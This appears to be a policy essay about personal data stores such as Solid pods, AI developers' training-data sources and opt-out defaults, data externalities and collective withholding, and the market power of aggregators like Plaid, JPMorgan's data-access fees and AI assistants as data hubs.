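Some Solid prototypes let a user keep her data in a pod and choose which AI model reads it. Adi, Anggita and Kurniawan built one, DIKE-Chat, which they describe in *Decentralized Generative AI Framework with Solid*. The user logs in with her Solid account and gives the app permission to read her pod. The app copies the data into temporary storage and passes it to a model such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Llama, Kimi or Qwen. She can switch models in the middle of a conversation. The app then saves the conversation in her pod, so she can take her history from one model to another.

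The researchers asked DIKE-Chat five questions about public transport and scored the answers for relevance and for avoiding made-up facts. DIKE-Chat averaged 4.8 out of 5 on both, slightly below ChatGPT's 5.0. In longer conversations it covered topics well but scored only 3 out of 5 for both coherence and style, because each model wrote differently. People who tried it noticed the changes in style, though they felt they had more control over their information.

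Adi and colleagues say their system protects privacy better than ordinary chatbots, but they didn't test what the companies behind the models kept, inferred or trained on. Their questions about buses and trains couldn't have shown much about that. Once a model on a company's servers receives data from a pod, the company can do the same things with it as with data from a bank. A user who switches between models may also give the same records to several companies instead of one.

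A personal data store makes it easier for a user to leave a developer, because she takes her history with her. It could also let her see some of the conclusions drawn about her. Inrupt's *Why Consumer AI Needs a Data Integrity Foundation* (2026) sets out six requirements that Schneier proposes for personal stores, and the first includes keeping inferred preferences in the store, where she could correct them. None of the six limits what the AI company keeps for itself.

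The table shows whether each measure stops the developer from making each use of the renter's records.

| Measure | Read | Keep | Infer | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending less | Yes, for what she withholds | Yes, for what she withholds | Partly, since summaries can be revealing | Yes, for what she withholds |
| Model on her device | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Device and cloud model together | Yes, except what the messages contain | Yes, except what the messages contain | Partly | Yes, except what the messages contain |
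| Sealed hardware | Yes, if the hardware and software are sound | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, though the model itself still infers | Yes, on the same condition |
| Several models, one pod | No, once she gives permission | No | No | No |

### The rent question in the cloud and on the phone

Suppose the renter sends a cloud assistant a year of transactions. At two payments a day, that is about 730 records, most with a date, an amount and a merchant. The model calculates that she has $9,600 left over for the year, or $800 a month, and tells her that a $300 rent increase would cut her monthly cushion to $500. For the model to produce that one figure, the developer has received a record of every visit to the pharmacy, every payment to the therapist and the dates on which her partner paid his share.

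A short program on her phone could do the same sum without a language model. She would choose the smallest monthly cushion she could accept, say $400. The program would subtract twelve increases of $300 from $9,600, leaving $6,000 a year, or $500 a month. Since $500 is more than $400, it would send the assistant only the word "yes". A developer that knew the increase and the cushion could work out that she has at least $700 a month to spare, but not where her money goes.

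A developer can learn more by asking repeated questions. Suppose it knew only that she had between nothing and $1,600 to spare each month, and its assistant could ask the phone unlimited yes-or-no questions. It could ask whether she had at least $800, then $1,200, $1,000, $900 and $850. The answers would be yes, no, no, no and no, so the developer would know that she had between $800 and $850. Each question halves the range, so the phone would have to limit how many questions it answers or refuse to give finer detail than, say, $500 steps.

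A single "yes" also omits useful warnings, such as that a yearly average may hide a December bonus, or that the deposit may fall due in the same month as her car insurance. The cloud model could cover these without her records by writing a checklist of what to consider before agreeing to a higher rent. The phone would then fill in her figures and show her the result. The developer would learn that she had asked about a rent increase but nothing about her bank account, unless she typed the $500 back into the chat to ask whether it was enough.

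## Would user-held data change what models learn in general?

A cloud model can write the renter a checklist about deposits and moving costs even if her phone never shares her payment records, because its developer trained it on what many other people have written about renting. A user-held architecture could change what models learn in general only if much of their training data came through channels that users control and developers lost something when people withheld it.

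### What developers train on

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each general model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images. The text came from public collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and from OpenAI's own web crawler. OpenAI also used material from partners, private datasets it does not name, and people's conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings. Some of the rest was synthetic data, written by earlier OpenAI models, and experienced professionals created examples of office work.

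Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists similar sources, including users' chats with Gemini. Meta adds public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It says public and licensed data give its models breadth, while people's interactions with its AI help it keep improving particular features.

None of these companies publishes the share of its training data that came from users. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed the summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave most of them a C for transparency and found that no company had listed the specific websites it crawled. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much users' chats contributed to a model.

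A rough estimate suggests that bank data could add little to what models learn in general, and pods hold far less data than banks share. If each of Britain's roughly 9 million data-sharing connections carried two payments a day, at 20 tokens per payment, a year of them would come to about 130 billion tokens, or 1.3% of a 10-trillion-token training set. Most of those records go to accounting software, lenders and budgeting apps rather than assistant developers, and a model learns less from rows of merchants and amounts than from the same quantity of prose.

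Conversations probably matter more than their volume suggests, because they show what people ask for and where answers fail. OpenAI commissions examples of office work, presumably because the web does not supply enough of them.

A pod also can't protect what its owner publishes. Bluesky users can choose who hosts their posts, but the posts are public. In November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, released a dataset of a million Bluesky posts for machine learning, then withdrew it after users objected. Other people soon released larger datasets.

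### The current defaults

Chats are the main contribution most people could withhold. James (2026) reports in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect conversations to improve their answers.

OpenAI has let ChatGPT users opt out of training since April 2023, and it leaves out business customers' data by default.

Anthropic used to train on personal chats only if the user had turned the setting on. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, told users to choose whether to allow training by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic presents this as a choice, but Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* treats it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. Allowing training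 also extends how long Anthropic keeps the chats, from 30 days to five years.

Fortune (2025) reported that Meta began training on adults' public posts in the EU on 27 May 2025. According to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), the company also trains on people's conversations with its AI, and Europeans can object to the use of their public data through a form.

Google is moving in the other direction. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* as of October 2026, one setting controlled both chat history and training, so users who refused training lost their history and Gemini's connection to Gmail and Google's other office apps. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google announced on 17 November that it would separate chat history from training, with training off by default. It is unclear whether the new default will apply to people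 who already had the old setting on. Google will also keep chats for about two months when history is off, up from 72 hours. A similar switch for Search history is coming, according to *You can soon block Google's AI from training on your Search history* (Bonggolto, 2026).

| Developer | Does it train on personal chats? | Last main change | Connected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Opt-out added April 2023 | Excludes medical records; chats about bank records follow the general setting |
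| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user turns it off | August to October 2025 | Excludes raw content, but not what is copied into a chat |
| Google | Yes, if history is on; off by default under the new controls | Announced November 2026 | May train on them |
| Meta | Yes, though people in the EU can object | May 2025 in the EU | Muse users can opt out |

The last column shows that the developer's policy decides whether connected records reach a training set. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes raw content that Claude fetches through connectors. But Google may train on Gmail or Drive files that someone with a personal account shares with Gemini, according to its *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. A pod would treat both companies alike, since it would receive only a permitted request from each.

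Meta does not train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so one person can make everyone's messages available for training.

### What one person's data reveals about another

In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues argue that data externalities lead people to share too much data and get too little for it.

The simplest case has two people, the renter and her partner. Suppose one number describes each person's spending habits, scaled so that its variance is 1, and the two numbers have a correlation of *r*. Before anyone shares, the developer's uncertainty about each of them is 1. If the renter's number turns out to be *x*, the developer's best guess for her partner is *r* times *x*, and the uncertainty left about him is 1 − *r*². With *r* at 0.8, that is 0.36. The developer has lost 64% of its uncertainty about a man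 who shared nothing. (Acemoglu and colleagues add random noise to the shared data, which makes it somewhat less revealing.)

This pushes prices down. Suppose full knowledge of either person is worth $100 to the developer, and each would want $50 for it. If her partner has shared nothing, the renter won't accept less than $50. Once he has shared, she has only 0.36 of her privacy left to protect, so she will accept $18. The same is true for him. The developer can therefore buy both sets of data for $36, although the couple together give up privacy they value at $100. As *r* approaches 1, the price approaches zero.

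In that example the developer gains more than the couple lose, so the trade is worthwhile overall. It is no longer worthwhile if the partner values his privacy much more, at $300. The developer then pays the renter $50 but doesn't buy the partner's data, because it would cost too much. It still gains knowledge about both of them worth $164, while the partner loses $192 and receives nothing. Counting the renter's $50 loss of privacy, the three are $78 worse off in total. Acemoglu and colleagues show that closing a data market can improve welfare in cases like this, and that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem.

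Few people have someone so similar to them, but a developer has data on millions who are slightly similar. If every pair of people has a correlation of 0.3, data from *n* others leaves an uncertainty about the renter of 1 − *nr*²/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). That is 0.91 with one other person and 0.76 with ten, and it never falls below 1 − *r*, or 0.70, however many people share their data. Other people's data can reveal the 0.30 she has in common with everyone else, but in this model the developer can learn the remaining 0.70 only from her.

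*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a firm that sets prices. As more consumers join, each one adds less to what the company already knows, so it can pay each of them less. With enough consumers, the company captures the entire value of the information. When consumers are alike, it also earns the most by selling anonymous, market-wide data. A consumer in this model can stay anonymous and still be worse off, because the firm has learned what people like her will pay.

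Bergemann and colleagues point out that the externality can also be good. One driver's location helps other drivers avoid traffic, and someone who never shares a chat still gets a model that other people's chats improved. For general models, this benefit may well outweigh the harm, which is a reason not to treat withholding data as good in itself.

### What a developer loses when people withhold data

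One person's refusal makes no noticeable difference to a model, which is the starting premise of *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025). Even many refusals may change little. In the example above, the uncertainty about the renter rises from 0.7007 to 0.7014 if half of the 1,000 people refuse to share their data.

Language models show a similar pattern. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the models' error in predicting text. One part of the error, 410.7/*D*^0.28, shrinks as the number of training tokens *D* grows. At 10 trillion tokens, it is about 0.094 out of a total of around 1.8. Losing a tenth of the tokens would add about 0.003 to the error, and losing half would add about 0.02.

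This is only a rough guide. The researchers used at most 500 billion tokens, and the calculation applies their formula to twenty times that many. It also assumes that the missing text resembles the rest, and it doesn't cover the later stage of training, where conversations are probably most useful.

Text is harder to replace when little else resembles it. In 2025 a team in Switzerland trained small models with and without the web pages whose publishers refuse AI crawlers. Leaving those pages out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but the models did worse on biomedical questions when the training data excluded the major publishers in that field. *Data Leverage* (2020) makes the same point about users. It defines a data strike as people withholding or deleting data to weaken a system, and suggests recruiting heavy users or targeting one genre of film recommendations.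 Organisers could use learning curves, which plot a system's performance against the amount of data, to decide how many people they need.

Europe's GDPR provided a test outside the laboratory. The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that tracked visitors to travel websites. After websites had to ask for consent, the company saw about 12.5% fewer consumers. But it could follow the rest for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers, which made up for some of the loss.

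Organised users seem better at steering a system than at damaging it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) tested what happens when fans of a song coordinate where they place it in their playlists. The recommender suggested the song much more often, and the quality of its other suggestions barely changed. In the study of two collectives, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

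Nobody outside the companies has measured what an assistant developer would lose if most users withheld their chats. Google's new default could produce the first large test. If few people turn training on, Google will have to rely more on synthetic and commissioned data, and any effect on Gemini may be visible to outsiders.

### Acting together

Since a single refusal achieves so little, some people have tried to bargain as a group. Their clearest success came in 2021, when the English health service planned to gather family doctors' records into one central database for planning and research. More than a million people opted out in about a month, and doctors' organisations objected. The government postponed the scheme and promised that patients could have their data deleted later. Chatbot users also have an official way to refuse, but unlike the patients, they are not dealing with ministers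 who need votes.

Protest against a company has worked less well. In June 2023, moderators of thousands of Reddit forums temporarily shut them because the company had begun to charge for access to its data. Reddit kept the charges and pressed the moderators to reopen. Early in 2024 it licensed its users' posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year, and the users got none of the fee.

A data cooperative is a member-owned organisation that manages access to its members' data. MIDATA, founded in Switzerland in 2015, lets members store health data in an account and decide which research projects may use it. It has supported medical studies, including one on pollen allergies, but it remains small. In a data trust, trustees have a legal duty to manage data in the interests of its beneficiaries. Britain's Open Data Institute ran three pilots in 2019, none of which grew into a large working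 trust. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a trust for the data from a new district in Toronto. Critics objected to a company designing the body that would oversee it, and Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project in 2020.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows both the strength and the limits of this approach. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech for it in ten days. Te Hiku refused to sell the recordings and used them to build speech recognition that the community controls. But the training data for Whisper, the speech model OpenAI released in 2022, included 1,381 hours of Māori speech from other sources.

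Copyright holders have more power than chatbot users because developers may need their permission. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had infringed the rights of songwriters represented by GEMA, a German collecting society, by using their lyrics. Nobody represents chatbot users in this way, and they have usually accepted terms that allow training. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business customers' data from training by default, probably because businesses sign contracts and can take their spending elsewhere.

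The main objection to trusts and cooperatives is that they add another intermediary, which a thief could break into and whose managers might neglect the members. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a mediator that would alter each person's data before passing it on, so that it revealed nothing about anyone else. In the case of the couple, it could subtract *r* times the partner's number from the renter's, but it would have to know the partner's number to do so. The same objection therefore applies to the mediator, because it would have to hold everyone's data in order to protect it.

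A cooperative could at least return to its members the money that the company in Bergemann and colleagues' model keeps. But it could charge a good price only if the developer couldn't get similar data elsewhere. The developer could get ordinary chats about rent from people who hadn't joined. Te Hiku's recordings or a hospital's records of a rare disease would be much harder to replace.

### Secrets and general patterns

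Individual control protects a person's secrets much more than it limits general capability. A model can sometimes repeat its training data word for word. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually began to print text it had trained on, including people's contact details. If no training set contains the renter's salary, no model can leak it that way. She can keep it out almost alone, although her partner could still type the same facts into his own account.

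A user has to opt out of training early to limit what models learn from her chats. If she turns training off, Anthropic stops using her stored chats in future training runs, but models it has already trained keep what they learned. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 and older models to write some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, so something an old model learned from a user's chats might reach a new one even after she opts out.

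Developers can separate secrets from patterns with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. The model would learn what the renter in the earlier example has in common with other people, but very little that is particular to her. The noise also lowers the model's quality. In 2025 Google trained a small model, VaultGemma, this way and found that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Only the developer can apply the method, so a pod can't ensure that it is used.

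The renter may not want to limit general capability anyway, since she benefits when the model's checklist improves. But a more capable model can also infer more about her from the same three totals.

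## Do these systems concentrate power in intermediaries?

A developer can learn general patterns without the renter's help, but to read her bank records it normally has to go through a company that already connects to her bank. In the United States, ChatGPT, Muse and Perplexity all use Plaid. Such a company might gain power because it can read the records, or because it can refuse or charge the firms on either side, and it can have one kind of power without the other. For example, an Indian account aggregator can't read the records it carries, but if it were the only one, it could still set the price of carrying them.

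### Why hubs form

According to OpenAI, Plaid connects more than 12,000 financial institutions to over 9,000 apps. Linking every app directly to every institution would take 12,000 × 9,000, or 108 million, links. With a hub, each institution and each app needs only one link, for a total of 21,000. Plaid lists over 8,000 apps on one page of its site, which would lower the totals to 96 million direct links and 20,000 with a hub.

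The 108 million is an upper limit, because Plaid's institutions are in 17 countries and a budgeting app in Ohio does not need to connect to a Spanish bank. But even a fraction of those links would be too many for most companies to build. Plaid explains that institutions organise their data in many different ways, so a single link can take a lot of engineering time. If one link took two weeks, one engineer would need about 460 years to connect an app to all 12,000 institutions.

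The arithmetic explains why hubs exist, but not why one hub should beat the others. Three competing hubs that each connected everybody would need 63,000 links, still less than a tenth of one percent of 108 million. For one hub to dominate, its size has to give it some further advantage.

### The case that one hub wins

Awrey and Macey argue in *The Promise & Perils of Open Finance* that open finance concentrates power in intermediaries. A larger aggregator spreads its costs over more customers and has data on more payments. It can use that data to train better software for interpreting bank records, which attracts more apps and brings in data on more payments. Plaid, for example, trained its model for recognising income on records from across its network.

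Plaid won over programmers before it won over banks. When it launched in 2013, few banks had interfaces of their own, and a programmer who wrote for Plaid didn't have to write for each bank separately. As the apps became popular, customers pressed their banks to give the apps access. Awrey and Macey add that a platform which lets outside programmers build freely on its interface gives up some of its power to take advantage of them later, which makes them more willing to specialise in it.

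A dominant aggregator could raise its prices until it took most of the value of the connection, cut off particular firms, or enter its own clients' markets. A price comparison site, for instance, needs a steady supply of account data. An aggregator that opened a rival site could charge the existing one more for data, or rank loans on its own site by how much each lender paid it. Awrey and Macey fear that aggregators would then guard customers' information much as banks did before open finance.

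The comparison of aggregators is weaker than it looks. Plaid could reach about 11,000 institutions, while its competitors MX, Yapily and Yodlee reported between 1,400 and 1,800 each. But MX's figure counts its clients, and the cited Yodlee page counts client companies worldwide. Plaid's figure counts banks whose customers it could reach. It had no agreement with the vast majority of those banks and relied on screen scraping, which a competitor could also have done.

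Visa's attempt to buy Plaid produced better evidence. Visa agreed in January 2020 to pay $5.3 billion. The US Department of Justice sued that November to stop the purchase, arguing that Visa wanted to remove a potential competitor. Visa's chief executive had described Plaid as having "a huge lead in the connector business", and the department concluded that other firms could not easily replicate Plaid's connections. Visa gave up the purchase in January 2021, so no court ruled on the argument. But Visa's executives had written their assessments of Plaid for internal use while deciding whether to spend billions, and they had little reason to flatter it.

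The lawsuit kept Plaid independent but did not make aggregation less concentrated. Investors valued the company at more than $13 billion three months later, although its value had fallen to about $6 billion by 2025, as many other financial technology firms lost value too. Card networks also bought other aggregators. Mastercard paid about $1 billion for the American company Finicity in November 2020, and Visa bought the Swedish company Tink in 2022.

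### How concentrated is aggregation?

The best American figures come from JPMorgan, which received 1.89 billion third-party requests for customer data in June 2025. Plaid accounted for 57% of the requests from intermediaries, according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). EMARKETER's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out* reports that Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya together make more than 95% of the requests. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if the squares of all the firms' percentage shares total more than 1,800. Plaid's share alone gives 57², or 3,249.

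These figures cover only one bank, and they count requests rather than customers. A JPMorgan employee complained in a memo that aggregators read accounts several times a day even when the customer isn't using the app, so an aggregator that refreshes more often looks larger. Still, Plaid would have to refresh accounts much more often than its competitors for this to explain most of the gap.

The best reply to Awrey and Macey is that the United States is a special case. It has about 9,900 banks and other deposit-taking institutions, compared with Britain's 357, and it left aggregators to build the links to them. If each of Britain's 140 providers connected directly to the nine large banking groups, there would be 1,260 links, all free and built to the same standard. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, recommends that US policymakers study Europe's experience with common standards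 and rules on who may have access.

Awrey and Macey would accept much of this reply. They propose a licence for aggregators, a common standard, a duty to serve every firm on reasonable terms, and a ban on aggregators offering financial products themselves. The dispute is whether standards would be enough without the duty to serve and the ban.

Open banking in Britain suggests that equal legal access to data might not prevent concentration. In 2021 TrueLayer, a London aggregator, claimed to carry more than half of the open banking traffic in Britain, Ireland and Spain. The figure is old and comes from the company itself, and several rivals have grown since then. But the claim was plausible even though every competitor had the same legal access to the banks.

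South Korea's MyData system looks less concentrated. Kakao Pay has about 20 million subscribers, roughly a tenth of the 190 million MyData sign-ups, and 57 licensed firms share the rest, but sign-ups are a poor measure of use. India has licensed more than a dozen account aggregators, which follow one technical standard, but no reliable public figures show how customers' consents are divided among them.

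Apps can also reduce a hub's power by using several hubs. Fintech Takes, an industry newsletter, compares aggregators to credit bureaus and suggests that firms may come to choose the best source for each request. If one aggregator connects 90% of an app's customers, another connects 80%, and their failures are unrelated, trying the second whenever the first fails will connect 98%. This makes the app more reliable and strengthens its bargaining position. Customers benefit from competition among aggregators, but more companies may hold copies of their records.

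Leaving an aggregator altogether is harder. The aggregator usually holds the access tokens, so an app that switches to another has to ask its customers to log in to their banks again. If an app had a million connected customers and 30% ignored the request, it would lose 300,000 connections. Even an app that could easily rewrite its software therefore has a strong reason to stay with Plaid.

### JPMorgan's fees

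Awrey and Macey expected aggregators to replace banks at the top of the financial system, but in 2025 JPMorgan, the largest American bank, made the largest aggregator pay for customer data. That July, JPMorgan sent aggregators price lists for data they had been getting for free. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025) reports that the fees would come to hundreds of millions of dollars, with the highest fees for payment companies. One source said some fees would exceed a company's revenue from a transaction by as much as 1,000%.

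The 2024 CFPB rule had banned such fees, but the CFPB had by then asked a court to throw the rule out. Almost all financial technology firms opposed the fees and at first refused to negotiate. A trade group was preparing a lawsuit when Plaid, one of its members, agreed in September to pay. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025) quotes a former CFPB official as saying, "The biggest player has already caved." By mid-November JPMorgan also had paid agreements with Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya.

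JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, argues that third parties should pay for using the banking system, be liable for the risks they create and use data only as the customer authorised. The bank does bear costs. By its count, customers started only 13% of the June requests, while the rest served purposes such as improving products or preventing fraud. But JPMorgan had an interest in making the traffic look unnecessary, and some of it benefits customers. For example, an app that warns a customer about an overdraft has to check her balance when she isn't using it.

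*JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (Biswas, 2025) reports that JPMorgan also accepted lower fees than it had asked for and made concessions about how it handles requests. Its spokesperson said that "the free market worked", but the agreements look more like a bargain between two powerful companies, because most firms don't have the bargaining power of either side. Plaid could drop a bank with 5,000 customers and lose little business, while those customers' apps would stop working. JPMorgan has so many customers that an aggregator without them would be much less useful to apps.

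### Who can afford the fees?

The companies haven't published their prices, so any estimate of what they might mean for an app is rough. EMARKETER cites CNBC's guess that the agreement could cost Plaid up to $300 million a year. At June's rate, Plaid makes about 12.9 billion requests to JPMorgan a year, so that would be about 2.3 cents per request, though the true price is probably lower.

If Plaid passed on the whole fee of 2.3 cents per refresh, an app that refreshes a customer's account twice a day would pay about $1.40 a month for each JPMorgan customer. The table compares the cost for several kinds of recipient.

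| Recipient | Requests a month | Cost at 2.3 cents each | Share of a customer's monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting app that charges $3 a month | 60 | $1.40 | Nearly half |
| Free budgeting app | 60 | $1.40 | It has no payment to cover it |
| Assistant that charges $20 a month | 60 | $1.40 | 7% |
| Assistant that reads only when she asks about her rent | 1 | 2.3 cents | About a tenth of one percent of $20 |

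Plaid has not passed the cost on so far. A spokesperson said the agreement would not change existing contracts or prices, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid and JPMorgan Reach Customer Data Sharing Agreement*. Plaid can keep that promise more easily while only a few banks charge. If they all did and Plaid passed the cost on, a large assistant developer could cover it from other income, while a small app might have to close or find another use for its customers' data. Laura Huntley, a consultant quoted by Bloomberg, expects high fees to raise the barrier for smaller firms.

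Fees have one advantage for privacy, because a company that pays for each request has a reason to make fewer. A company would pay far less if its assistant fetched the renter's balance only when she asked than if it synced her records all day. But the fee depends on the number of requests, and one request for a full year of transactions can reveal more than sixty requests for a balance. Pricing each kind of data separately would do more to discourage excessive collection.

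The CFPB seems likely to allow fees in some form. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the agency was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. With ten free requests a month per customer, the renter's question would cost nothing, and the app that refreshed twice a day would still pay about $1.16. This would protect occasional use better than a price on every request. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expected either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on how the agency designed the fees.

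The private agreements may matter as much as the new rule. Justin Schardin, an analyst who spoke to Bloomberg, thinks the CFPB would find it hard to ban fees again once banks were charging them. The banks that blocked AI agents from logging in with customers' passwords have also removed one way to avoid the fees.

### Does the assistant become the hub?

Aggregators usually specialise. Plaid connects financial accounts and b.well connects medical records, so neither handles the other's data. An assistant that uses both can combine their data with the user's email and shopping data. From these four sources, it can draw on 11 combinations of two or more, none of which a single source could provide.

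Suppose the renter's bank records show that she has started saving for a deposit, her email contains a reply from a letting agent, and her calendar lists two viewings of one-bedroom flats. Each fact is unremarkable alone, but together with an older memory that she splits the rent with her partner, they suggest she is planning to leave him. Plaid couldn't have worked this out from her payments, and her email provider wouldn't have known about the savings. An assistant with all of this information could infer it while answering a question about her budget.

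An assistant also has a direct relationship with the user, which most aggregators lack. Awrey and Macey worried about Plaid Portal partly because a service that customers use themselves could help Plaid compete with its clients. Each month, 200 million people ask ChatGPT about money, twice the 100 million users that Plaid claims for its whole network. Lenders that get credit card applications through ChatGPT may need OpenAI's approval more than Plaid's.

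Assistants benefit from some of the same effects that helped Plaid. Services want to connect to the assistant with the most users, and users prefer the assistant that connects to the most services. A common standard weakens this effect. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for connectors, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A company can now build one connector and offer it to several assistants, much as a British bank can serve many apps through one interface. Plaid also helps new assistants compete, because a start-up can buy the same bank connections that OpenAI uses.

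India's experience with payments suggests that shared connections may not be enough to keep power from concentrating in the apps people use every day. Its instant payment system, UPI, lets customers of many banks pay through competing apps, and a non-profit body runs the neutral hub. Yet two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handled about 85% of UPI payments in late 2024. In 2020 the operator announced a 30% limit on any app's share, but it has postponed the limit several times because it can't easily enforce it without turning customers away.

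Assistants could follow the same pattern, and they would be harder to leave than payment apps. A user can replace a payment app in minutes, but an assistant accumulates memories that make its answers better. The renter could transfer a partial copy of these memories by asking ChatGPT to write them out and then pasting the result into another assistant. She would lose her old conversations unless she exported them too, and she would have to reconnect each of her accounts.

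The market is still open, though, since three competing assistants offer bank connections through Plaid and many people use more than one assistant. There is much stronger evidence that an assistant can combine data from many sources than that one company will do it for most people.

### Pod hosts and phone makers

A pod host is well placed to become a hub because it stores all the data the user wants to combine and, in an ordinary set-up, can read it. But hosts have little power now, since few people have pods and a company that refused to deal with a host would lose hardly any customers. If pods became popular, most users would probably choose one of a few large hosts, as most Bluesky users have done. In Flanders the host is a public company, so citizens could complain to a government they elect, but they would still depend on one organisation.

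Apple and Google already reach almost every smartphone user through their operating systems. They decide how apps ask for permission, what an assistant may read from other apps, and which assistant opens when the owner presses a button. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, which shows how valuable control over defaults can be. Assistant developers may want similar default placement.

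Apple used its control of the phone to get Google to supply the model behind the new Siri without being able to read users' requests. A small company would have found it much harder to get Google to accept those terms. Because this protection depends on Apple's power over Google, users who want the protection also have to accept that power.

Apple can also use privacy rules to its own advantage. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million over its tracking prompt. The authority accepted the prompt's aim but found that Apple had made consent needlessly complicated for other companies' apps and that this hurt small publishers most. If Apple rejected an assistant on privacy grounds, the developer would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

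The table compares how much each kind of hub can read with how much it can control.

| Hub | Can it read the renter's data? | Whom can it refuse or charge? | How can she leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aggregator | Yes, the accounts she links | Apps, which depend on its connections | She has little choice, because the app picks the aggregator |
| Indian account aggregator | No | Firms that receive data, within the limits of its licence | She can register with another |
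| Large bank | Yes, its own records | Aggregators, as JPMorgan has done | She can change banks |
| AI assistant | Yes, everything she connects | Services that want to reach its users | She can switch, but loses some of its memory |
| Pod host | Usually | Its users and perhaps apps | She can move the pod |
| Phone maker | Not if it uses sealed hardware and has no other access | Apps and assistants | She can buy a phone from the other system |

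### Which designs have spread power?

A common standard combined with a legal right of access has the best record of limiting intermediaries' power. British providers can connect to the large banks without an aggregator, and no British bank covered by the order can start charging for the required data, as JPMorgan did. The rules have brought in many firms but haven't stopped customers from concentrating at fewer of them.

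There is much less evidence on neutrality duties. When the European Commission proposed to relax the Data Governance Act in November 2025, its register listed a few dozen intermediaries at most, none of them widely known. The duties have applied to hardly any large intermediaries, so this record doesn't show that neutrality fails to spread power. The low uptake may mean that neutrality is hard to make profitable. An intermediary that can't use the data has to rely on fees, and people seldom pay to manage their permissions.

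India went further by combining a licence and a common standard with a ban on other business, which covers three of the four remedies that Awrey and Macey propose. Because its aggregators can't read the records, they can't train on them or use them to compete with lenders. This removes the advantage that Plaid gets from seeing more payments, but not the advantage of being connected to more institutions. A lender that receives the records can still hire an analytics company to interpret them, and if most lenders hired the same one, that company would learn what the aggregator couldn't.

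Easy switching can help users even when few of them switch. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T, the largest phone company, then cut its prices for toll-free service, presumably because its customers could now leave more easily. Bluesky's users have a similar freedom. Few have used it, but the option may still influence how the company treats them.

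For aggregators, the equivalent would be a right for apps to move their customers' permissions to a new aggregator. An app with a million connected customers could then switch without losing those who ignored a request to log in again. But if the permissions moved automatically, the renter's bank records would start going to a company she had never approved. A safer version would require telling her the new aggregator's name and the date of the change, and letting her refuse. The app would still lose some customers, but probably fewer than if they all had to log in to their banks again.
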